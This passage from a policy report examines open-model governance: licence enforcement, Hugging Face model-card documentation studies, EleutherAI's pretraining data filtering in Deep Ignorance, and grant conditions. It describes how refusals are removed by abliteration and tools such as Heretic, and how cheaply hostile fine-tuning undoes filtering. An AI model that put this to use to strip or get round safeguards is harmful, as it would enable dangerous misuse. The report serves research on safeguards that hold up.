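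Even with a valid copyright, it may be unclear who can sue. In *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell imagined that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass him online. He asked whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether the other company would have to. For BLOOM, the licensor is "the participants of BigScience", more than a thousand people with no obvious reason to pay for a lawsuit. The RAIL Initiative leaves enforcement to each licensor's discretion.

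### The open-source objection

Critics also object to calling these models open source. Under the usual definition, an open-source licence may not forbid particular uses. A commenter on the Open Source Initiative's forum called BLOOM's licence proprietary in *Report from BLOOM working group*, and ScanCode LicenseDB lists it as "Proprietary Free". Supporters call the licences open because people can use, change and share the models without paying. The dispute is partly about a word, but the definition also matters in practice because it lets developers use open-source software without having to ask whether the author would approve.

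BLOOM's restrictions rule out some uses that many people would defend. In a comment on yjernite's Hugging Face post *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher using the name murawaki objected to the rule about disclosing machine-written text. Murawaki hides messages in ordinary-looking text, a technique that could help people evade censorship but fails if the text is labeled as machine-written. A BigScience representative promised to discuss the complaint. The RAIL Initiative suggests asking the licensor for permission in such cases, which is reasonable if the licensor is a company with staff but much less practical if it is a volunteer project that has finished.

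### When a company obeys

Use restrictions have had a clearer effect on companies with a business to protect than on individual users. Civitai, for example, complied with Stability AI's ban on sexually explicit uses. Many individual users still made sexual images of real people with Stable Diffusion, even though its licence was adapted from BLOOM's, which forbids harassment.

Hugging Face could make uploaders less likely to drop a model's restrictions, without going to court. It already stores the licence and parent model that uploaders record, and the researchers used those records to find the licence changes. It could warn an uploader who labels a Gemma derivative "MIT", or show the parent model's restrictions on the derivative's page. The programmer in the invented example would then have seen the ban on medical advice before building the symptom checker. Someone determined to ignore the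 restrictions could still leave the parent model's name blank.

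## What changes the contents of model cards

Hugging Face doesn't require uploaders to write anything on a model card, so they can leave out the parent model's name. The site's template, a sponsor's wish for credit and the law could each influence what uploaders write.

### From a proposal to a default page

Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and colleagues proposed the model card format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), presented at a conference in 2019. Their card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are things that might make a model work better or worse, such as the age of the person in a photograph or the lighting. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the proposal included example cards for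 two models, one that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments.

The format suits models like these, whose answers are right or wrong and may be wrong more often for some groups of people. It suits a chatbot less well, because the main worry may be what it helps its user do. None of the nine sections deals directly with whether a model refuses harmful requests.

Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, which displays a text file called README.md as each model's card. Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell (2022), in *Model Card Guidebook*, introduced an updated template, instructions for filling it in, and a tool for people who don't program. An uploader now goes through roughly three steps:

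1. Upload the weights. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* tells users that a card is not a requirement, so they can publish a model with an empty page.
2. Add metadata at the top of the file. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists fields for the licence, language, training datasets and base model, which help people search the site. Uploaders who write the card in a browser see a form with the main fields. Training software often fills in some of them, and the site can work out others.
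3. Write the text. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends covering limitations and biases, and points to a button that imports the template with placeholders for the maker to replace.

Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* has sections on misuse, risks, training, evaluation and environmental impact, and a "Funded by" line for naming anyone who supported the model with money or computing. An optional "societal impact assessment" covers whether the model's makers tested it for child safety, nonconsensual intimate images and violence. The template has no field for reporting whether a fine-tuner has weakened the original model's refusals.

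The instructions divide the work among a developer, a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", someone such as a lawyer or ethicist who understands how technology affects society. A hobbyist has to fill all three roles. In a survey of eight people, Hugging Face's *User Studies* found that the sections on uses and on limitations and risks were the hardest to write. The company responded by suggesting wording based on the cards of popular models of the same type. It says this led to more cards but gives no figures. Such wording may accurately describe image generators in general but give users very little information about the one they are downloading.

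### What makers wrote in 2022

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on October 1, 2022, before the updated template came out. Two of the researchers worked for Hugging Face. Of the models, 32,111 (43%) had a card, and these received 90.5% of downloads. The team used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
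|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only about 7.5% of all models, including those without cards, had a limitations section. A section could also be present without being very informative. Among the sections on uses, 8.1% discussed misuse or uses outside the model's intended scope.

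Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 were standard text from two automated training tools, AutoNLP and AutoTrain, which estimated the carbon emissions and wrote the result into the card. This section and the training section were appearing in a growing share of cards, while the other sections were becoming less common. Makers evidently disclosed more when software wrote the disclosure for them.

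### A trial with 42 models

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card attracts users. They chose 42 models created in 2021 or 2022 from the 5,000 most downloaded. Each had either no card or a card of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote new cards averaging about 600 words, spending around 40 minutes on each. The team posted 26 of them in the week of November 7, 2022, and 16 the following week. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

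Downloads change for many reasons, so the team estimated the effect of the cards by subtracting the comparison group's change in downloads from the change for models with new cards, a method called difference-in-differences. In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the others, an estimated effect of −0.2 percentage points, or practically nothing. In the second batch, downloads of models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change.

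The positive result therefore rests on 16 models. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving was on November 24, within the three weeks after both uploads, and the comparison group had the same holiday. One or two models that became popular by chance could have produced much of the second batch's increase. The trial suggests that a good card may bring more downloads, but showing this convincingly would take many more models.

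*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar association across 66,909 models. The most-downloaded tenth had a median card length of 451 words, against 234 for the bottom 80%. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to papers and software. The longer cards may not have caused the downloads, since a well-known company has both the staff to write a long card and a name that attracts users. Even if they did, that would give makers a reason to add instructions and examples, but not necessarily anything about risks.

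### Has documentation improved?

More models have cards now than in 2022. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found cards for 67% of models in 2025, with a median length of 238 words. The average length in 2022 was 191 words. Since a few very long cards usually pull the average above the median, the typical card has probably grown. Counts of what the cards contain are less encouraging.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran a documentation tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The tool found a licence for 73% of them, a training dataset for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and a safety-risk assessment for 10%. Only 19 models reported energy consumption. The tool found no statement of intended use for any model, which can't be right, because Liang and colleagues had analysed sections on uses. It probably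 missed other information too, so the low figures are best read as minimums.

Popular models do better, at least on simple counts. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found that all but two of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 had a card, and 75% had safety-specific material. But the team relied on a keyword search, which can't distinguish a test for weapons knowledge from a passing mention of chemistry. Words associated with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks turned up in 256 cards, which seems high. The team also found that many safety sections were general disclaimers that didn't explain what the developer had tested or how the model had failed. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reached much the same conclusion from 100 cards, which often mentioned safety evaluation,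 bias and limitations but rarely described them in depth.

Model cards for fine-tunes are worse at documenting safety. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) started with 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of four small base models. A keyword filter kept 1,298 of their cards, and an AI judge classified 1,067 of those as describing the model's task but only 147 as documenting any safety intention or measure. The share documenting safety ranged from 2% of the models based on a small DeepSeek R1 to 11% of those based on Google's Gemma 3. The filter may have discarded some relevant cards, and the judge was a small model, but such errors would not easily explain so large a gap between task and safety documentation.

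*When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 159,000 models. The table puts it beside the newer counts.

| Source | Models | Training data | Limitations, bias or safety | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study cited in *When Models Meet Users* | 159,000 | 14% | 18% (bias) | 32% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads | 39% | 17% (limitations), 10% (safety risks) | 73% |
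| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded | – | 75% (any safety-specific material) | 85% |
| *Safety Direction Adapter* | 2,688 small fine-tunes and adapters | 13% | 5% (safety intention or measure) | – |

Much of the difference between rows comes from which models each team chose and what it counted. Makers may be labelling licences and datasets more often than before, but in the records that Longpre and colleagues analysed, the share of downloads going to models with no documented licence was nearly twice as high in 2025 as in the period up to 2022, and disclosure of training data fell. There is no good evidence that documentation of limitations and safety has improved since 2022.

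None of these studies reports separately on uncensored models, and the keyword search by 10a Labs is more likely to find models whose makers announce what they have done. Dolphin's recent cards include refusal test scores, so they disclose more about refusals than those of most ordinary fine-tunes. Judging by the examples in earlier sections, uncensored models' cards are more likely to omit what harmful help the model can give than information about refusals.

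### Templates, sponsors and the law

The template has the widest reach because every uploader can use it, but it works best for facts that software can fill in. It can include a heading that prompts makers to write about risks, but they can delete it.

Sponsors have more direct influence over an individual model maker, but they mostly seem to want an acknowledgment. Hartford credited sponsors in many of his model cards, but his warning to add an alignment layer disappeared from later ones. A sponsor that can ask to be named on a card could presumably also ask for a paragraph on testing, with almost no effort.

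The developer's own habits may matter more than either. Chae and colleagues found that the number of governance-related keywords in a card depended mainly on who made the model. Meta and Google used many, while Alibaba's Qwen used few. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. *ES-Trace* (2026) examined how 26 cards covered the ethical sourcing of models, including their data and labour, and also found that the main differences were between model families. The best-documented was StarCoder, from a project that Hugging Face helped lead. Users evidently don't avoid popular models whose cards contain little about safety, but changing the policy of a few large developers could improve many cards.

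Legal duties are harder to ignore, but they cover few of the people who upload models. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

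A typical fine-tune such as Dolphin 2.9 falls far below those numbers. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the usual training precision. Even if every chip had run at that speed, Dolphin's 480 chip-hours of training would come to 480 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵, or about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations. The EU threshold is nearly 6,000 times higher.

A fine-tuner doesn't automatically inherit the original developer's duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally counts as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Abliteration involves no training. The law may therefore improve the documentation of base models, especially on training data, while leaving that of most fine-tunes and uncensored models unchanged. Even the improvement for base models is uncertain, because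 developers can give regulators information that never appears on a public card, and those who released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What a host could do cheaply

Writing cards for other people's models is practical only for the most popular ones. At 40 minutes each, cards for the 5,000 most-downloaded models would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of one employee's time. The employee would have only public information, so couldn't report training data or failed tests that the makers had kept private.

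A much cheaper option is for Hugging Face to add a required field to the upload form asking whether the maker had removed or weakened the model's refusals, with "don't know" as an allowed answer. Chae and colleagues propose a fuller version, a safety card that records which other models influenced a model, how its developer trained its behaviour, and how it performed in safety tests. Users could then tell when a model had picked up its refusals from ChatGPT, a problem Hartford complained about in 2023.

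Developers could lie or leave out unfavorable results, so independent tests would help. Hugging Face already lets anyone propose scores for someone else's model and displays them with a "community" badge, but only for benchmarks the site supports. If those benchmarks included a standard refusal test, volunteers could fill in much of what developers leave out, though someone would still have to check for false reports.

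### Does disclosure change what people release?

There is little evidence that changing the contents of model cards makes the models safer. The 42-model trial measured downloads of models that were already public, and the other studies counted what was on the cards. In principle, a maker who has to report a refusal rate might run the test, dislike the result and fix the model before release. This could happen at a company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for customer service.

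A disclosure field is much less likely to influence developers who removed a model's refusals on purpose. For Dolphin's developers, a field showing that a model answers nearly everything would be free advertising. Developers can also become less honest in their disclosures if a host uses them mainly to decide what to delete, as Hugging Face seems to have done with the two GLM-5.3 versions.

People choosing a model for an application, such as the programmer building a symptom checker, are the most likely to act on a fuller card. Hugging Face could find out whether model makers respond too by showing a random half of new uploaders a question about refusals, then testing the models both groups release.

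## EleutherAI and the funding of safeguards that survive fine-tuning

A fine-tuner can delete the warning on a model card, and the tool Heretic can strip out most refusals in minutes. EleutherAI, a small nonprofit research institute, has worked on a safeguard that is harder to remove. The developer filters dangerous material out of the data before training, so the original model never learns it.

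### From a chat server to an institute

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord. They wanted an open equivalent of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI sold access to but did not release. They couldn't afford a large training run, so they borrowed other people's machines.

| Supporter | What it gave | What EleutherAI used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Google's TPU Research Cloud | Free time on Google's chips | GPT-Neo and GPT-J, 2021 |
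| CoreWeave, a cloud company | Nvidia chips | GPT-NeoX-20B, 2022, and later the filters described below |
| Stability AI | Computing and donations | Pythia, 2023 |
| Hugging Face, Canva, Lambda and the investor Nat Friedman | Donations and other support | Setting up the nonprofit institute, 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker | A grant | Research on how models work internally, from 2023 |

Google expects recipients of support from its programme to publish their results, which EleutherAI meant to do anyway. None of these supporters is known to have set a condition on what the models should refuse or leave out. Google and CoreWeave rent out chips, so they had a commercial reason to want more open models in use.

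At first EleutherAI mostly tried to build the largest open models it could. One of them, GPT-J, later became the basis of GPT-4chan. Pythia, by contrast, was a family of models saved at many points during training so that researchers could study how models learn. This change in purpose coincided with Stability AI's support, but a simpler explanation is that Meta and BigScience had released much larger open models in 2022, so there was less need for EleutherAI to do the same. EleutherAI was also interested in safety before most of its donors began supporting it. In 2021, co-founder Connor Leahy argued that safety researchers outside the big companies needed large models to work on.

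EleutherAI explained in its 2025 blog post *Deep Ignorance* that it had turned to training data because refusals and input filters are fragile, especially once people can run a model themselves.

### How the filter works

The full study is O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project with the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team wanted to remove text related to biological weapons from a collection too large for people to read, so they built a filter with two stages:

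1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, picked out key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. Software searched the training data for these terms, and any document with fewer than two of them stayed in. About 92% of documents passed at this point.
2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, judged the remaining documents. It could keep a harmless article that happened to mention pathogens.

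The team often skipped the second stage to avoid missing anything. Their "strong" filter dropped every document the keyword search caught. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that used more specialised text. Their "weak" filter worked the same way in the main phase but used the classifier in the final one, where it removed 4.96%.

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the classifier used 0.83% as many operations as training. Its share of machine time was probably higher. The whole filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, which takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations by the usual rule of six per weight per token. That is roughly 16,000 chip-hours if the chips ran at 40% of full speed. Filtering would then have taken about 18% as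 many chip-hours as training one model, presumably because the H100s were idle during much of the keyword search. But a team only has to filter its data once, and this team trained several models on the filtered data.

### What the filtered models didn't know

The team measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the team used two stricter versions. One kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the choices alone. In the other, which had 1,076 questions, the model rated each answer without seeing the rest.

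On the second version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. On the first, they scored lower than an unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, a safeguard applied after training, lowered the score further. Circuit breaking trains small adapters that scramble a model's internal processing of harmful text while leaving its processing of other text alone. The team also tested circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal signals to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model against it.

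Filtering had no noticeable effect on the models' general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. The team's test of ordinary biology covered school and college material but reasonably left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. The results therefore don't show how much less useful a filtered model would be to a virologist.

The main test was hostile fine-tuning, in which the team trained each model on two passes through the 24,453 sensitive documents, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models learned some of the material but still performed well below the unfiltered one.

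The team also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. This quickly undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. That may be the more useful result for an open community, because most fine-tuners aren't trying to restore such knowledge and could easily break a fragile safeguard by accident.

### What filtering can't do

A model can use information that its user supplies, even if it hasn't memorised it. The team wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract of the relevant paper. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

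The team played this down in a footnote, reasoning that someone who can search for the material hardly needs a model to repeat it. The lead author has since changed his mind. Writing on LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) says he thinks he based his earlier view too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025. He knows how to code, but he still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments. An attacker with the right papers might benefit in the same way.

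Filtering also seems to work on knowledge but not on behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with crime, from almost anywhere in its training data. If so, filtering would do little to prevent harassment or sexual role-play, which are common uses of many uncensored models. It can't stop likeness models either, because the person making one supplies the photographs used to train it.

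The team also tried adding documents that Claude had written with false biology. This gave no clear benefit, and fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

### How much it costs to undo

Later tests have been less favorable to filtering. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that renting the chips for one of the hostile fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. They say this is enough to reverse the safeguard. That is a slight overstatement, because the fine-tuned models had not fully caught up with unfiltered ones, but even several times $50 is very little money.

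Their own study used models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and measured, among other things, how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, more so in larger models, and hardly affected performance on other proteins. Most of the damage was to predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions about the family that includes influenza were almost unaffected. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored what the models had lost.

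Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make the effects of filtering survive more fine-tuning. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained the model for one step to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Restoring the missing knowledge then took 20 times as much fine-tuning as with filtering alone in their largest model, and three times as much in their smallest.

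| Study | Left out of training | Largest model | Fine-tuning needed to catch up with an unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text related to biological threats | 6.9 billion weights | More than 305 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | 12–20 hours on one H100, or $47–79 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | Medical text | 1 billion | 0.1 million tokens |
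| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | Medical text | 1 billion | 2.1 million tokens |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the teams measured different things. Predicting the next word of a medical paper is much easier to relearn than answering hard questions about viruses. Still, one H100 can process 2.1 million tokens in about a minute with a model of that size, so a twentyfold improvement on filtering is not yet much of an obstacle. In a longer attack, the suppressed model was also no better protected on medical questions than one trained with a finer kind of filtering.

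Computing may not be the main expense. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and that a truly dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. The difficulty of assembling such data is probably the best argument for filtering biology out of language models. The argument is weaker for protein models, because viral sequences are in public databases.

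The safeguard also protects a model only until someone posts a dataset for undoing it, or a model that has already relearned the withheld material, for everyone else to download. People already use Hugging Face to share datasets for removing safeguards, so the platform's rules would matter again.

### Who paid for *Deep Ignorance*

According to the acknowledgements, CoreWeave donated the chips on which EleutherAI developed the filters, a Cambridge fellowship programme called ERA paid part of O'Brien's costs, and the hostile fine-tuning ran on Isambard, a British public supercomputer. Seven of the ten authors listed the AI Security Institute as an affiliation, so the British government presumably paid for much of the staff time.

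Training the models was the largest expense. At the $2 to $5 an hour assumed earlier for an H100, each full run would have cost roughly $32,000 to $79,000. The team thanks Prime Intellect, a computing company, for help with faulty hardware during these runs, but doesn't say who paid for the machines.

Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, had the idea for the project, so none of the funders appears to have commissioned it. CoreWeave's chips were probably replaceable, since the final filtering run would have cost less than $15,000 at the same prices. The AI Security Institute would have been harder to replace, because its researcher Stephen Casper led the attacks and the comparisons with other safeguards. Without those, the paper would have shown that filtering works but not that its effects survive fine-tuning.

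The basic finding would probably have emerged anyway, because Anthropic published similar results at about the same time. But other researchers would not have had the 18 models EleutherAI released from the project, including the unfiltered one, with copies saved at up to 101 points in training.

Public funding may also have helped the criticism. Staff at the AI Security Institute worked on the protein study too, and published it even though it weakened a result their colleagues had helped produce. In an early announcement from the University of Oxford (2025), Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The filtering paper's own results don't support that, as the models did improve with fine-tuning. O'Brien now worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" and that companies will treat filtering as a complete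 solution.

### Which developers filter

Many developers filtered their training data before *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering for safety. The training data for two open biological models, ESM3-open and Evo 2, excluded many viral proteins and the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants. OpenAI reported removing some material on biological and other weapons from the training data for gpt-oss, which it released the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. But in 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the frontier developers who mentioned filtering explained precisely what they had removed or how well it had worked.

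The clearest recent case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model in December 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot AI removed hacking-related data from the training data because it didn't want an open model to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's test, in which the model had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux. A version trained with the hacking-related data succeeded on 90.5% of tasks within three attempts, and the released version succeeded on 81.0%.

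This doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the model can still do most of the tasks and is better at them than its predecessor. The method also differs from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. The company removed security data only from the later stages of training, so the model probably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its original training. Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much fine-tuning would close the gap. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the weights on Hugging Face on November 5, so anyone with enough hardware can now test this.

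It is unclear what persuaded Moonshot. China had proposed export controls on AI for generating malware about a week before the announcement. The company must have started training before then, although it may have known that rules were coming. There is no sign that an investor asked for the change.

Researchers have been more enthusiastic than developers about filtering training data. In a set of research priorities agreed in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call careful selection of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from a released model, though the safeguards they compare it with often fail after a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason to release weights openly. If filtering leads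 a company to release a model it would otherwise have kept closed, and someone then restores the missing knowledge, filtering could increase the risk.

A developer can reduce that danger by attacking its own model first. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and let it browse the web for the biology tasks. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already released. This kind of test is more informative than scoring a filtered model before anyone has tampered with it.

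### Acting on the original model

Filtering training data requires only a few developers to act, and their decision carries over into every fine-tune, merge and compressed copy, whereas a rule for fine-tuners works only if thousands of people follow it, many of them anonymous and opposed to restrictions. Hartford could make a filtered model answer every question, but it would still get the dangerous ones wrong unless he or its users supplied the missing material.

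None of this requires the community's agreement, but users can choose a different model. When Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, many users complained and stayed with the previous version, and the company loosened the filter within weeks. People who want a model for coding or fiction would be much less likely to notice that its training data lacked information about making viruses more infectious. But anyone who did want that information could switch to an older model or one from a less careful developer.

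Filtering suits knowledge of biological weapons better than coding ability, because few customers pay for the former. Bengio and colleagues point out that strong coding ability is valuable but also useful for cyberattacks. Moonshot kept its general coding data, which may be one reason its filter had such a modest effect.

### What gets lost, and who decides

Subjects in WMDP-Bio include viral vectors, which doctors use in gene therapy, and methods for reconstructing viruses, which vaccine researchers need, so a keyword filter that discards one document in twelve will remove a lot of legitimate science. Rathi and Radford address this by removing individual words or fragments and keeping the rest of the document. A researcher can also give the model the relevant papers, which works for the same reason as the attack with abstracts. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting only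 trusted users connect the model to a database of sensitive material, but the developer of an open model has no way to tell researchers from attackers.

Readers of O'Brien's posts raised a different objection, that a sufficiently intelligent model might work out the missing facts from general chemistry and biology, and that a developer could prevent this only by making the model worse at science. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too weak to test this, and the objection becomes more serious as open models improve.

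Whoever trains the model chooses what to remove. A user can see a refusal and remove it, but a gap in a model's knowledge is hard to notice and much harder to fill. A government could use the same method to keep a massacre or a banned political movement out of a model, and the gap might be harder to undo than the pro-Beijing answers that Nous trained out of Qwen. The method in *Deep Ignorance* is fairly open, with public code and an unfiltered model for comparison, although the team withheld the removed documents as a precaution. Commercial developers have disclosed much less, though they could list the subjects they filter and the share of documents removed under each without giving attackers useful material.

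## The conditions that grants and compute awards carry

EleutherAI's supporters apparently set no safety conditions. The terms of four programmes, from gifts of $5,000 to an award of $152 million, show what funders ask for instead.

### What four programmes require

AI Grant, which the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross set up in 2017, gives open-source projects $5,000 to $50,000 in cash or computing with "no strings attached". One grant rewarded work on GGUF, the file format TheBloke used for his copies of Dolphin.

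Google's TPU Research Cloud supplied the chips for EleutherAI's early models. The program has a pool of more than 1,000 devices (*TPU Research Cloud*). According to Google's *FAQ*, users must share their research, give Google feedback and follow the company's AI Principles. They pay only for storage and other small cloud costs.

Meta's *Llama 3.1 Impact Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2024), a ten-page contract, offered organisations up to $500,000 to apply Llama 3.1 models to a social problem. Meta's *Fostering Innovation and Economic Opportunity* (2025) reports that ten recipients shared just over $1.5 million for projects such as AI advice for farmers.

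The largest award went to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle that makes open models. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) promised Ai2 $75 million to build models for scientists, and Nvidia promised another $77 million for the same work.

| Condition | AI Grant | TPU Research Cloud | Llama 3.1 Impact Grant | NSF and Nvidia award to Ai2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
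| Release | Project must be open source | Share the research in some form | None, but Meta may publish the results | "Fully open" models |
| Licence | None further | None stated | Llama licence applies | None named in the announcement |
| Credit | None | Suggested wording | Meta may publicise the recipient | Ai2 credits NSF on its project page |
| Acceptable use | None | AI Principles and Google Cloud's rules | Llama's acceptable use policy | None in the announcement |
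| Safety testing | None | No specific test | No specific test | None in the announcement |
| Reporting | None | Feedback on the programme | Annual report; financial records on request | Annual reports, under NSF's general rules |
| Breach | Nothing stated | Google can suspend or end cloud services | Meta can withhold money or demand a refund | NSF can withhold money or end the award |

The last column covers mainly NSF's side, because its announcement doesn't describe any terms that Nvidia set.

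Most of Meta's detailed conditions protect the company from legal trouble. Recipients may not spend the money on lobbying, elections or anyone under sanctions. Applicants had to describe their "responsible practices", and Meta could disqualify proposals that left this out. But responsible practice was not among the five criteria Meta used to rate proposals.

Even so, Meta's contract is the only one of the four under which breaking a model's use policy could clearly cost the recipient money. Meta counts the policy as part of the grant's terms and can ask for a full refund. Other people who fine-tune Llama face only a remote chance of a lawsuit. Meta used much the same clause in a grant for research on evaluating language models.

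However, Meta pays the whole sum at once, so it would have to recover the money after a breach. It also accepts only established organisations, which excludes the individual hobbyists who make many uncensored models.

### An uncensored model and Google's chips

Dolphin V2 8B Abliterated is an uncensored model that the developer 0arch-io made from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Featherless AI, which hosts the model, describes it in the listing *Dolphin V2 8B Abliterated* as "Developed for TPU Research Cloud (TRC) research". The name suggests Hartford's Dolphin series, but the listing doesn't mention his team, and Hartford and colleagues didn't list Google, which runs TRC, as a sponsor of Dolphin 3.0.

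The listing is weak evidence that Google supplied chips. It is a reseller's description that gives no dates, project name or amount of chip time, and only Google or 0arch-io could confirm it. But if it is accurate, the case is a useful test of the programme's terms.

Releasing the model would satisfy the requirement to share research. Google's *AI Principles* are more of a problem, because they commit the company to projects whose benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" and to rigorous testing and safeguards. Featherless AI gives results from three tests of general ability and none of safety. It warns that the model has "no content filters" and that its creators aren't responsible for how people use it.

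That fits badly with a commitment to safeguards, but it isn't clearly a breach. Google wrote the Principles about its own work and set no threshold for models to meet. 0arch-io could reply that a model without refusals is useful for research, which is how Featherless AI presents it.

Google Cloud's rules don't settle the matter either. Google forbids customers to use its cloud services for illegal activity, malware or nonconsensual explicit images. Training a model that would help with these things isn't obviously the same as doing them, and the rules cover Google's services, not weights that somebody has downloaded. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) lists forbidden content in more detail, but it applies to generative AI in Google's own products. If Google found a breach, it could close the account but not recall the model.

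Denying the project the chips would probably not have stopped it. Featherless AI reports 1.35 million training examples with a maximum length of 4,096 tokens, so one pass through the data used at most 5.5 billion tokens. For a model with 8.2 billion weights, that would take about 190 hours on one H100 and cost $380 to $950, using the same assumptions about chip speed and rental prices as for EleutherAI's models. Repeated passes would multiply the cost, but shorter examples would reduce it.

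Google can also change the condition by revising its Principles, without announcing any change to the programme. In February 2025 it dropped its promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance (Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). Researchers who agree to follow the current Principles therefore promise less than those who agreed to the earlier ones.

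Google could presumably also add a safety test, since it must have added the AI Principles requirement after the programme began. The launch announcement, *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud*, came out in 2017, a year before the company had any AI Principles.

### The Allen Institute award

NSF chose a cooperative agreement, under which a US agency stays more involved in the work than it does with an ordinary grant. NSF's *Research Infrastructure* lists the award as running to July 2030 and shows that NSF has so far committed $18.1 million of the $75 million. Most of NSF's money is still to come, so it has far more leverage than Meta has after paying a lump sum.

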